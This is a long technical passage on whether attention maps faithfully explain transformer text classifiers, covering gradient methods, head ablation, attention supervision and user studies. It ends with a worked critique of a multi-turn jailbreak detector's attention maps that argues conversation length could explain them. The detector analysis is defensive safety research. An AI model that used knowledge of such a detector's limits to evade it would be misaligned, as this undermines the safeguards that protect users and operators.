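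Attention scores reached only 62.4, but the comparison disadvantages them. Wang and colleagues converted them to labels with one threshold for all dialogues, although an attention score has no absolute meaning. Moreover, agreement with annotators measures plausibility.

A second test used film reviews of more than 500 words. Each method selected one segment per review, and Wang and colleagues trained a separate, simple classifier on the selected segments. With 64-token segments, the classifier's accuracy was 81.8% on SWIPE's selections, 77.2% on attention's and 64.4% on random ones, compared with 82.4% on full reviews. SWIPE is evidently good at finding a passage that reveals the reviewer's opinion. But the test measured whether another classifier could recover the correct label, so it doesn't show what SWIPE itself relied on, and the formula is better evidence for that.

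On forum posts sorted into 20 topics, the gated sum reached 87.3% accuracy and attention pooling 87.0%, so the more transparent design lost no accuracy. That design depends on encoding the segments separately. When Wang and colleagues ran BERT on the whole text and scored each token's vector, accuracy stayed the same but the scores were no longer informative, because the vectors had become similar. Even two transformer layers between the encoder and the scores lowered the F1 score for labelling turns from 80.0 to 67.9 in the sum without a gate, though it stayed at 81.3 with the gate. A developer who adds context to help the classifier process turns like "Yeah" therefore has to check the segment scores again.

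### Tracing the logit back to the input

Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods, which follow the whole computation from the input vectors to the output, over attention weights, which belong to only one step of it. They also found it odd that researchers had been judging attention by its agreement with gradients, since a developer could use gradients directly if they are good enough to serve as the standard.

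The simplest correction multiplies each segment's attention weight by the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight. For a single linear pooling layer, that gradient is the segment's own logit, so the product is the segment's contribution. This explains one decision at one layer, but it doesn't trace the contribution back to the words it came from.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the logit among the vectors of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the input words. If the segments contributed 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to a logit of 2.0, the next step divides the 1.6 among the vectors that produced the first segment's vector. In the ideal case, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

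Attention complicates the division because the input determines both the value vectors and the weights that multiply them. A word such as "not" might add little through its own value vector and still change the output by shifting weight to another word. *AttnLRP* (2024) therefore also propagates relevance through the attention weights. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient for a chosen class, then combines the layers as rollout does. Unlike plain rollout, this method can produce different maps for different classes.

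### Layer-wise integrated gradients, step by step

Mersha and Kalita (February 2026, *Explainable AI*) also combine gradients with rollout, in a method called context-aware layer-wise integrated gradients. It explains one decision of a trained transformer for a class the developer chooses.

The first step measures the relevance of each item in every layer. An ordinary gradient can be misleading because the output may have levelled off. For example, if the output is tanh(a + b) with a = 2 and b = 1, its value is 0.995, but the curve is so flat there that the gradient is only 0.01. Multiplying the inputs by this gradient gives 0.02 and 0.01, which add up to far less than the output. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, here zero, to the actual input. The average is 0.33, and multiplying the inputs by it gives 0.66 and 0.33, which add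 up to the output apart from rounding.

Mersha and Kalita apply this to the vectors x of a layer, with a baseline x′ of zeros and m = 50 points along the line:

Rₜ = Σ_d (xₜ_d − x′ₜ_d) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂y_c/∂xₜ_d

The gradient of the class logit y_c is taken at point k, and d indexes the entries of item t's vector. Item t supports the class if Rₜ is positive and counts against it if Rₜ is negative.

The second step computes the gradient of y_c with respect to every attention weight in every head. The third scales the items' relevance to a common range, multiplies it by these gradients, and averages the result over the heads. The attention weights themselves don't appear in this product. Like rollout, the third step then adds the identity matrix. The formula can also mix in relevance on its own, but Mersha and Kalita set the coefficient to remove this term in all their experiments.

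Finally, the method rescales each row and multiplies the matrices of all layers. Mersha and Kalita write this product from the first layer to the last, the reverse of rollout's order. The order changes the result, so a developer has to check which order an implementation uses. For a model with 12 layers, the method takes about 600 forward and backward passes per text, so Mersha and Kalita recommend it for audits and error analysis.

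They describe the final map as signed, but the third step can lose the sign. In the favourable review, the complaint about slow service has a weight of 0.6 and an own logit of −1, and the praise has a weight of 0.4 and an own logit of 3. For one linear pooling layer with fixed weights, the first step gives the correct contributions, −0.6 and 1.2. The gradients with respect to the weights are −1 and 3. Dividing the contributions by the larger one, 1.2, gives −0.5 and 1, and multiplying these by the gradients gives 0.5 and 3. Both products are positive, so the complaint appears to support the label. In a transformer, an item's contribution and gradient can differ in sign, so negative entries do occur. But when an item counts against a class and more attention to it would also lower the logit, the product is positive. The relevance scores from the first step don't have this problem.

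Mersha and Kalita ran deletion tests only on images. In order of importance, they either added image patches to a blurred picture or deleted them from the original, and measured the area under the model's confidence curve. A good explanation gives a large area for insertion and a small one for deletion.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 0.448 | 0.437 |
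| Integrated gradients | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| Mersha and Kalita | 0.617 | 0.215 |

The new method did best, and the method of Chefer and colleagues clearly improved on basic relevance propagation. The comparison did not include *AttnLRP*. On text, Mersha and Kalita measured only the overlap with words that people had marked in film reviews. Their method had the largest overlap, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

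A reader can easily justify a map after seeing it, as one of Mersha and Kalita's examples shows. In a forum post about Christianity, the method gave "thief" and "night" negative relevance. They consider this appropriate because the words are metaphors that don't directly characterise the topic. But the New Testament compares the day of the Lord to a thief in the night, so positive relevance would have looked just as sensible.

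### Where gradients fail

Gradients follow the whole computation, but they don't necessarily rank the words well. Basu and Chakraborty found that the words with the highest gradients often preserved a language model's prediction less well than random words. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that the quality of a ranking depends a lot on the network. The table gives the average share of words that had to be removed under each ranking before the label changed, over five datasets and two kinds of attention score; a lower share means a better ranking.

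| Ranking of the words | Recurrent network (LSTM) | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Input times gradient | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Effect of deleting each word | 0.42 | 0.44 |

In the recurrent network, both gradient methods, input times gradient and integrated gradients, were better than attention weights. In BERT, integrated gradients were only slightly better than attention weights, and input times gradient was clearly worse. Deleting each word in turn worked best for BERT, but this kind of test favors both that method and LIME.

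These results weaken the case for switching to gradients without testing them first. They don't support using attention weights either, since those did worst in the recurrent network and second worst in BERT. Bastings and Filippova are right that an explanation of the output should take account of the whole network, but several methods do so and disagree with one another, so a developer has to compare them on the classifier being explained.

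### What removing a head shows

A researcher can intervene in the network instead of calculating importance. Head ablation usually replaces the output of one attention head with zeros and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that this mainly tests whether the model needs the head, not whether the head is enough to explain the behaviour. A loss of accuracy also doesn't show what the head computes.

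Zero can be an unusual output for a head. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a complaint detector's logit for every text. Setting its output to zero would make the detector miss many complaints, even though the head does not help distinguish complaints from other texts. Mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over many texts, would leave every logit unchanged. But the average can also be unusual for a particular text, so mean ablation only reduces the problem.

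A small effect is hard to interpret too. If two heads supply the same evidence and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, while removing both changes the label. The review also describes backup heads, which become active only when a researcher removes another head. In that case, the model used the removed head in the normal run, even though its output hardly changes without it. Some heads suppress an answer, so removing them improves performance.

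If ablating a head changes the label of one conversation, the head mattered to that decision. If ablating it lowers accuracy over a thousand conversations, the head usually helps with the task, but it may not have affected the label of the conversation that a developer wants to explain. Neither result validates the head's attention map, because ablation removes the weights and the value vectors together. The effect may come from the information the head passes on and not from where its weights are highest.

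Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a head to test a more specific claim about it. The review describes experiments in which suppressing heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output more than suppressing random heads did. This supports the claim that these heads contribute to toxic output, though they may also have other functions.

### Shifting weight towards function words

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, published in July 2026, changed the attention weights without removing any heads. It tested the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a language model carry context forward. If attention to these tokens matters, increasing it should help the model use earlier text. The intervention added a constant δ of up to 2 to the attention score of every such token, in all layers and heads.

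At δ = 2, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, but absolute increases of only 0.0018 and 0.0027.

The models' use of context did not improve as predicted. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement. Llama 3.2 3B got worse, by up to 5 percentage points, but this result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so its net change was almost zero.

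The paper checked the weight change only at a distance of five tokens, while several of the missing improvements concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The increase in weight on function words is also surprisingly small, because adding 2 to a score multiplies the weight by 7.4 before normalisation. In a single row, the final increase would be only about 20% if function words already had about 80% of the total weight. Either function words dominated many rows from the start, or changes in later layers offset part of the shift.

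In the same paper, inserting new commas at clause boundaries lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007 at a distance of 80 tokens, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. The paper concludes that function words help through what their vectors contain rather than how much attention they receive. This is plausible, because a new comma adds a vector, while changing the attention scores only reweights existing ones. However, the content words were inserted at random positions, so the difference may partly reflect where the tokens were placed.

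The experiment gives some evidence about the usual role of attention to function words in small generative models. It doesn't explain any single output or show that pooling weights in a classifier are irrelevant. The intervention treated all heads alike, so it could also have helped in some heads and done harm in others.

### Heads with several jobs

Describing a head's usual role requires looking at many kinds of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool from the AI company Anthropic for doing this and used it on heads in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had described one of these heads as helping the model track line width, because it attends from one line break to the previous one.

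On a wider range of texts, the same head also connected the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". In years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", it attended from the second part to the first. When Luger and colleagues reduced the head's queries, keys and outputs to a few main dimensions, the three behaviours formed separate groups. They are therefore fairly likely to be unrelated functions, although the researchers did not manage to split the head into three, which would have been a more direct test.

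A developer who looked only at texts with line breaks would miss the other two functions. Even with random sampling, if a fifth of a head's strong attention serves a second function, none of five randomly chosen maps will show it about a third of the time. Ablation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because removing the head disrupts all its functions at once.

Seeing an attention head perform a function in many examples doesn't establish the function's limits. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, one head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the attention maps had suggested that it handled all years from 1000 to 1999.

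The label given to a head can also be too narrow. Earlier work had identified another head as choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts where it attended most strongly contained such a question. It seems to locate whatever relevant content the model is about to repeat, such as an answer, a sentiment label or a speaker's name. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one broad function, but they examined only a handful of examples in detail.

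A third head shows why the words on an attention map may not explain the map's pattern. In 98% of 185 test sentences, each listing five cities and a country, the head attended more from the country to the one foreign city than to any other city. Yet in a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries, even though Zambia's name does not appear at the position it attended to.

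## What people conclude from highlighted text

People who read a heat map usually can't delete words and rerun the classifier, so they judge the map by whether the dark words look like good reasons for the label. If they do, readers may be tempted to conclude that the classifier works sensibly and that the label is right. Researchers have turned this judgement into a score by asking people to highlight the words that justify a label and measuring how well a map matches their highlights.

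### Agreement with human highlights

*HateXplain* (2020) introduced a collection of social-media posts that annotators labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal, highlighting the words behind each choice. The paper uses three measures of agreement from the *ERASER* benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues. For example, annotators might highlight four words of a post, two of which are among the three words with the highest attention weights.

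Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either, which gives 2/5, or 0.4. Only a value above 0.5 counts as a match, and the IoU F1 score summarises the matches. Token F1 combines precision (two of the map's three words are right) with recall (the map includes two of the four), which gives 0.57. For the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), a researcher lowers the threshold for highlighting step by step and tracks how precision changes as recall rises. Within one text, this measure depends only on how the weights rank.

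The measures do not always correlate. On *HateXplain*, *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 between IoU F1 and token F1, but only 0.01 between IoU F1 and AUPRC.

The three agreement scores compare a map with the human highlights without using the classifier's output, so they would be the same even if the classifier ignored every highlighted word. High agreement therefore shows only that a map is plausible, and low agreement doesn't show that it is unfaithful. For example, if a classifier's decision depends on the name of an ethnic group, a faithful map highlights the name, while annotators highlight the insult next to it.

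The rating instructions in *Disagreeing Rationales* tell annotators to score faithfulness as well as plausibility from the text, the highlights and the predicted label. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness applies here too, so asking people to rate faithfulness directly doesn't solve the problem.

### Training attention to look plausible

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, tried three ways of making maps match human highlights. Their classifier was a recurrent network with one attention layer. They used the *HateXplain* posts, about 3,500 restaurant reviews, and e-SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 training pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added a term for attention to the usual training objective,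 with λ controlling its influence:

loss = classification loss + λ · attention loss

Regularisation penalises evenly spread attention weights. It made the maps only marginally more plausible, and too large a regularisation strength λ harmed both the maps and the classification. With λ at 0.06, the F-score on e-SNLI fell from 0.815 to about 0.793, and in one sentence pair only "with" was highlighted in the first sentence and "rug" in the second.

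Semi-supervision pulls the attention weights towards a map built by a simple rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives. In e-SNLI, 73% of the words people highlighted belong to these types. For posts and reviews, the rule also uses how often annotators highlighted each word, so it still depends on human highlights. This method left classification performance stable and made the maps more plausible for reviews and sentence pairs. Plausibility barely improved for hate speech, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. The AUPRC levelled off near that of the rule's map, at 0.65 for reviews and 0.52 for posts.

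Supervision trains the map on the human highlights. Applying it directly to the attention weights didn't work, because the weights must add up to 1, whereas people can highlight any number of words. Nguyen and colleagues therefore turned each attention score into a separate number between 0 and 1 and trained these numbers to overlap with the highlights. Plausibility rose on all three datasets. Classification did not get worse on posts and reviews, but it did on sentence pairs. They attribute this drop to the annotation instructions. Annotators had not marked words that both sentences share, and a classifier may need those words to recognise that one sentence follows from the other.

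Encoder depth mattered more than the choice of method. With three or five recurrent layers instead of one, the maps were less plausible under all three methods. Preliminary experiments with BERT-like models gave "little hope" of finding a single layer or head with plausible maps, and Nguyen and colleagues remain doubtful about deep transformers in general. They did not test whether their classifiers relied on the words highlighted in the improved maps.

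In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), human judges rated explanations from supervised attention above those from ordinary attention. But their preference also measures plausibility.

### When training changes only the map

Supervising attention with highlighted text can hide a shortcut that the original map would have revealed. Suppose a review classifier has learned that reviews mentioning brunch are usually positive. The sentence about brunch has a weight of 0.5 and an own logit of 4, so it adds 2 to the text's logit. Annotators highlighted a different sentence, and supervision lowers the weight on the brunch sentence to 0.1. If training also raises the brunch sentence's own logit to 20, it still adds 2. The map now looks sensible, but the classifier relies on brunch as much as before. Pruthi and colleagues produced misleading maps on purpose, but a developer could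 produce one this way while trying to improve the explanation.

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) found evidence of this in a transformer that classified sentences from film reviews. They trained its top-layer attention to match human highlights, then checked whether other explanation methods also shifted towards the highlighted words. In a separate experiment, they supervised attention rollout instead and forced its mismatch with the highlights to stay small. The table gives agreement with the human highlights on a scale from 0 to 100. ALTI and DecompX are two other methods that trace contributions through all the layers.

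| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Top-layer attention supervised | Rollout supervised, with a strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

Supervising the top layer more than doubled the agreement of its own map and hardly affected most of the others. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifier kept using other words in its lower layers, where the extra training term didn't measure them. Supervising rollout under the strict limit moved every method towards the highlighted words, which suggests that the classifier relied on them more. But its F1 score fell from 94.4 to 91.1, and it also did worse on four other collections of reviews.

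Better classification after supervision is therefore weak evidence that a model has started to use the highlighted words. With top-layer supervision, average F1 rose slightly on those four collections, but most explanation methods showed no greater reliance on those words. The gains also vary by task. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) supervised the last layer of four small transformers and found average improvements in only six to eight of 14 tasks, depending on the model.

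Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervised a single head in BERT's eighth layer. The table compares their results with those of the *HateXplain* classifiers. Where a slash separates two figures, the first is without supervision and the second is with it. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency indicate a better explanation.

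| Classifier | IoU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, *HateXplain* | 0.167 / 0.222 | 0.643 / 0.841 | 0.278 / 0.281 | −0.001 / 0.039 |
| BERT, *HateXplain* | 0.130 / 0.120 | 0.778 / 0.626 | 0.447 / 0.424 | 0.057 / 0.160 |
| BERT, Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.130 / 0.539 | 0.778 / 0.753 | 0.447 / 0.417 | 0.057 / −0.013 |

In the recurrent network, agreement with annotators rose clearly, but comprehensiveness barely changed and sufficiency got slightly worse. Eilertsen and colleagues quadrupled IoU F1. Their sufficiency results support their description of the maps as more faithful, but comprehensiveness fell slightly. They report similar results for all heads in layers 6 to 11. If almost any head can learn to reproduce the human highlights with little effect on accuracy, its map may reflect the extra training more than the classifier's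 decision.

Supervision is more likely to narrow the gap when the classifier has few ways to bypass the weights. The network of Zhang and colleagues encodes each sentence separately and applies the supervised weights just before the final layer, so only a longer vector could compensate for a low weight. Supervision raised accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points over unsupervised attention on four questions about the reliability of clinical trials. These gains are consistent with the network using the marked sentences well, but a developer would need to compare erasure tests before and after supervision to confirm it.

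### Whether more plausible maps are more faithful

Even without supervision, a map that matches human highlights might be more likely to be faithful. Basu and Chakraborty tested this on GPT-2, DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B, using only e-SNLI. For each text, they measured the IoU between the human highlights and the 20% of tokens with the highest importance scores. They compared this with the win rate, the percentage of random token sets that score worse than the explanation in an erasure test.

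The correlations for attention were 0.016, 0.033 and 0.016, and those for gradients lay between −0.018 and 0.019. None differed significantly from zero. Each calculation used between 351 and 493 texts, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14. The tests could have missed a weaker correlation, but it would have little practical use, since even a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in win rates.

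The result may not hold for other tasks, partly because the highlights in e-SNLI leave out shared words. GPT-2 is also a poor test case because it classified only 31% to 34% of the sentence pairs correctly in Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of prompts, about the same as guessing among three labels. There is little reason to expect human highlights to match the basis of a guess, so the results for the two larger models are more informative.

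For another task, *Disagreeing Rationales* reports a correlation of −0.28 between AUPRC and a graded version of comprehensiveness on *HateXplain*, so closer agreement with people went with slightly lower comprehensiveness. Neither result supports substituting human agreement for an erasure test.

### What medical experts thought of the maps

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) studied whether attention maps help people who have to classify documents themselves. Five medical experts each sorted 200 abstracts by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. A transformer suggested a type and gave its probability. In three conditions, the interface showed the attention weights, averaged over the heads of the last layer, as background colour, text darkness or bars under the words. In a fourth, it showed plain text.

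The experts did not find the highlighted words very useful. Their ratings peaked at around 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and many averages were close to 2, whereas the model's probability scored above 4 for every type of study. Ratings also varied with the form of display. For systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75, although people can compare bar lengths more precisely than shades of colour.

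Carvallo and colleagues report neither how accurately the experts classified the abstracts nor how long they took. They asked instead about workload, on scales where a higher score means more of the quality in question:

| Display | Mental demand | Time pressure | Effort | Own performance | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 61.6 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 55.3 | 30.3 |
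| Darkness of text | 49.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 50.6 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 59.1 | 49.4 |

The experts found the task easier and less rushed with background colour than with plain text, but rated their own performance lower. Five people are too few to establish whether these differences are real, especially as the scores varied widely. The transformer had an average F1 score of 0.97 in testing, so the experts probably saw few errors that a map could have helped them notice. These experts saw little value in the maps, but the study does not show whether the maps were faithful or whether they changed anyone's decision.

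### Highlights as a guide to reading

A map can still save time if it leads a person to the right passage. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019), Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues asked 41 volunteers to assess the reliability of four trial reports each and highlight the text that supported their judgements. For two of the four reports, chosen at random, a system called RobotReviewer suggested judgements and highlights, which the volunteers could change. One of RobotReviewer's two models was the supervised network of Zhang and colleagues.

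The average time per report was 755 seconds with suggestions and 824 without. After adjusting for differences in speed between volunteers, Soboczenski and colleagues estimated that suggestions reduced the time by 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 38%. The volunteers also received suggested judgements, so the highlights may account for only part of the reduction.

Some volunteers worried that reviewers would read only the suggested text. Soboczenski and colleagues reply that the assessments still took more than 12 minutes on average and that people edited or replaced 38% of the highlights. These changes show that people did not accept every suggestion, but they do not show that people found what the system had missed. On average, the suggested highlights contained 90% of the text in the volunteers' final versions, but this figure does not account for passages that both the system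 and the volunteer overlooked.

Highlights can speed up checking even when they don't come from attention. In *HoT* (2025), language models marked the facts that supported their answers, and people checked the answers in nearly 25% less time. The paper reports people's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect answers, which matters because a convincing highlight could help people accept a correct answer but also make them miss an error.

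Highlighting does not have to be faithful to how the classifier made its decision if a person reads the highlighted passage and bases their own decision on what it contains. Suppose a classifier flags a 40-turn conversation as a complaint and highlights the turn in which a guest says the soup was cold. A manager can confirm the complaint by reading that turn, whether or not the classifier relied on it.

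The manager must also be able to read the other turns, and must not treat pale shading as evidence that a turn contains no complaint. If staff will in practice read only the highlights, the developer needs to know how many relevant passages the map misses. To measure this, people have to search whole conversations without seeing the map. Comparing the map with a simple keyword search would show whether the attention weights are better at finding complaints.

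The manager's conclusion also has to be about the conversation, not the detector. If neither the highlighted turn nor the rest of the conversation contains a complaint, the manager can overrule the label but still doesn't know why the detector assigned it. Even if the highlights look sensible, the manager needs evidence of the detector's accuracy before accepting later labels without reading the conversations.

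## A worked case: the attention maps of a jailbreak detector

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) presented a detector from the security company Zscaler in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. It labels a whole conversation with a language model as safe or as a jailbreak, which here means an attempt to extract forbidden content. The researchers infer from averaged attention maps that the detector has learned to recognise escalation, meaning that the requests become more harmful from turn to turn. That may be true, but the maps would look much the same if a simpler explanation were true.

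### From turns to a label

The detector first encodes each turn separately. It puts a speaker marker in front of the text, cuts the turn to 256 tokens and runs it through a pre-trained 12-layer transformer. For turn t, this gives a summary vector sₜ of 768 numbers and one vector for each token. If a conversation has more than 24 turns, the detector keeps only the last 24. Encoding 24 turns of 256 tokens separately takes about 1.6 million attention weights per head and layer, whereas encoding them as a single text would take 37.7 million.

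A second, smaller transformer then works on the summaries. It adds two trained vectors to each one, pᵢ for the position in the conversation and rᵢ for the speaker's role:

xᵢ = sᵢ + pᵢ + rᵢ

The conversation token, an extra trained vector at position 0, collects information for the decision. In each layer's self-attention step, the conversation token and all the turns attend to one another, so a turn can also attend to later turns. In the cross-attention step that follows, the queries come from these vectors, and the keys and values come from the tokens of all the turns. This lets the detector pick up a phrase that a turn's summary has lost. The detector that produced the results has four such layers with eight heads each, although the paper's list of settings gives three layers.

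After the last layer, attentive pooling computes a weight αₜ for each turn's output oₜ and adds the weighted sum to the conversation token's output c:

z = c + Σₜ αₜ oₜ, logits = W z + b

A softmax over the two logits gives the probability of a jailbreak.

Cross-attention weights in this design refer to clearly defined text, because the token vectors of turn 5, for example, contain only that turn and a signal for its position in every layer. Self-attention weights are this easy to interpret only in the first layer, because each layer mixes the turns. The published maps show how the conversation token attends to turns and tokens in the layers before pooling, but they omit the pooling weights αₜ, which act closest to the decision.

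### The company's own results

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 8,182 were safe and 5,856 were jailbreaks. The detector found 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems they tried, found 78.3% and flagged 5.8%.

The company tested the detector on a benchmark it put together itself. Hu and colleagues describe the test as out-of-distribution, meaning that its data differ in kind from the training data. They removed conversations that overlapped with the training set, but 81% of the safe conversations in the test came from four collections that also supplied safe conversations for training, so the claim is doubtful for safe conversations. The detector was also trained on nearly 100,000 labelled examples of the task, an advantage that a general language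 model doesn't have.

### What the averaged maps look like

To make the maps, Hu and colleagues took 500 safe and 500 jailbreak conversations of at least four turns from the test set and averaged the conversation token's attention at each position. In safe conversations, the first three turns received about 40% of the self-attention. In jailbreaks, attention was spread more evenly, with more on later turns. The ratio of the jailbreak average to the safe average was 0.67 at turn 2 and peaked at 2.7 at turn 14.

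The cross-attention ratios were larger: 6 at turn 9, 11 at turn 15 and 16 at turn 21. The highest ones were at odd positions, which are user turns if the user speaks first and the two sides alternate. Hu and colleagues conclude that the detector has learned an implicit "escalation detector" that gives more weight to evidence from later user turns. They say this emerged without any explicit training signal about positions. However, the detector receives a trained vector for every position and every role, so it can distinguish a late user turn from an early one regardless of what the turns say.

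### What conversation length alone would produce

Suppose that the detector gives every turn of a conversation the same weight, so that the map contains no information about content. Suppose also that 90% of safe conversations and 50% of jailbreaks have 6 turns, and that all the others have 24. A turn then has a weight of 1/6 in a short conversation and 1/24 in a long one. The averages depend on what happens to conversations that end before the position in question:

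| Position and averaging rule | Safe | Jailbreak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2, which every conversation has | 0.154 | 0.104 | 0.68 |
| Turn 20, missing turns count as zero | 0.004 | 0.021 | 5 |
| Turn 20, only conversations that reach it | 0.042 | 0.042 | 1 |

If missing turns count as zero, the ratio climbs from 0.68 to 5 even though the detector weights all turns equally. The proportions are invented, so the near match with the published 0.67 is not significant, but the direction of the trend doesn't depend on them. If jailbreaks tend to be longer than other conversations, equal weighting gives them a lower average weight at early positions and a higher one at late positions.

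Hu and colleagues don't state which averaging rule they used. Their appendix lists the shortest and longest conversation from each source, but not the average length of either class. The rule matters a great deal. If they averaged only over conversations that reach a given position, equal weights could produce a ratio of at most 24/14, or about 1.7, at turn 14 and 24/21, or about 1.1, at turn 21, so the published ratios would need another explanation.

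If missing turns did count as zero, the appendix can be used to estimate roughly how much conversation length could explain. Sources with any conversations of 21 turns or more supply 35% of the jailbreaks. Among the safe conversations, 278, or 3.4%, come from a set described as having at least 20 turns (though its listed range starts at 4). If all the conversations in these groups were long and no other safe ones were, equal weights would give a ratio of up to about 12 at turn 21. Length could therefore easily account for the self-attention ratio of 2.7, but probably not for the whole cross-attention ratio of 16. Under the same assumption, a random sample of 500 safe conversations would contain only about 17 long ones, so a few unusual conversations could change the late ratios considerably.

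Even the apparent concentration of attention on early turns in safe conversations may not be real. The median conversation in the benchmark has eight turns, so equal weights would give the first three turns 37.5% of the attention, close to the 40% that Hu and colleagues report.

### Peaks at user turns

The number of turns alone would not explain why the cross-attention ratios peak at user turns. The detector drops a final assistant turn before it classifies a conversation, so its input ends with the user. If every conversation also starts with the user, any that reaches turn 20 also reaches turn 21. With equal weights, the two positions would have the same average, and the ratio would change in steps of two turns without peaks.

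Extra weight on the last message could produce such peaks. Suppose that the detector always puts a weight of 0.2 on the last turn, whatever its content and in safe conversations and jailbreaks alike, and spreads the rest evenly over the other turns. Suppose also that 10% of jailbreaks end at turn 21, 5% of safe conversations fill all 24 positions, and no other conversations reach turn 20. If missing turns count as zero, the ratio of the average weight in jailbreaks to that in safe conversations is 2.3 at turn 20 and 11.5 at turn 21.

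Message length could have a similar effect, because cross-attention distributes its weight over tokens. Suppose user messages have 120 tokens in long jailbreaks and 30 in long safe conversations, while assistant replies fill the limit of 256 in both. If every real token has the same weight, a user turn receives about three times as much weight in a jailbreak as in a safe conversation with the same number of turns, and an assistant turn receives about 0.8 times as much. This effect multiplies with that of conversation length, so the table's factor of 5 and this factor of 3 would together give a ratio of 15. Hu and colleagues report an average of 1,962 tokens per conversation but no figures for the length of user messages in each class.

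Odd positions also don't always belong to the user. If a conversation has 31 turns and begins and ends with the user, the detector drops the first seven, so positions 1 and 21 hold turns 8 and 28, which are both assistant turns. This affects only conversations that the detector shortens, but those contribute to the late positions where the ratios are highest.

Equal weights per turn can't explain the cross-attention spike at turn 4 in the safe maps. The spike is 0.30, nearly three times as high as at any other position, but equal weights would give turn 4 at most 0.25 and never more than turn 3. Hu and colleagues suggest that the detector uses early assistant replies to confirm that the conversation is harmless, but turn 2 is also an early assistant reply and has no such spike. The detector giving more weight to the last turn could also explain the spike. All ten safe sources in the appendix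 include four-turn conversations, and turn 4 was the last turn in these if the map analysis kept the final reply.

### Even averages from uneven maps

The more even jailbreak average can't establish that the detector follows a pattern across the conversation instead of relying on a single suspicious turn, although Hu and colleagues read it as a sign of this. If the detector saw ten jailbreaks of ten turns each and put all its weight on a different turn in each, the averaged map would give every position 0.1, even though no single map was even.

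In about a fifth of the benchmark's jailbreaks, the harmful request is a single turn placed late in an otherwise harmless conversation. High weights on late user turns would make sense in these conversations, even though they contain no escalation to detect. The averages may also combine 32 heads in four layers, and the paper doesn't explain how it merged them. Mapping gradual and sudden jailbreaks separately, and measuring the spread of the weights in each conversation before averaging, would be much more informative.

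### What the ablations support

Hu and colleagues also trained versions of the detector without some of its parts:

| Version | Recall | Precision | Safe conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector, four layers | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| One layer | 90.3% | 95.6% | 3.0% |
| Self-attention without cross-attention | 90.8% | 92.7% | 5.1% |
| Cross-attention without self-attention | 78.3% | 95.0% | 3.0% |
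| Mean pooling | 75.6% | 92.1% | 4.6% |

The full detector finds about 970 more jailbreak conversations than the version with mean pooling, a gain of 16.5 percentage points in recall. Both versions use the same kind of turn encoder, so this is good evidence for the design.

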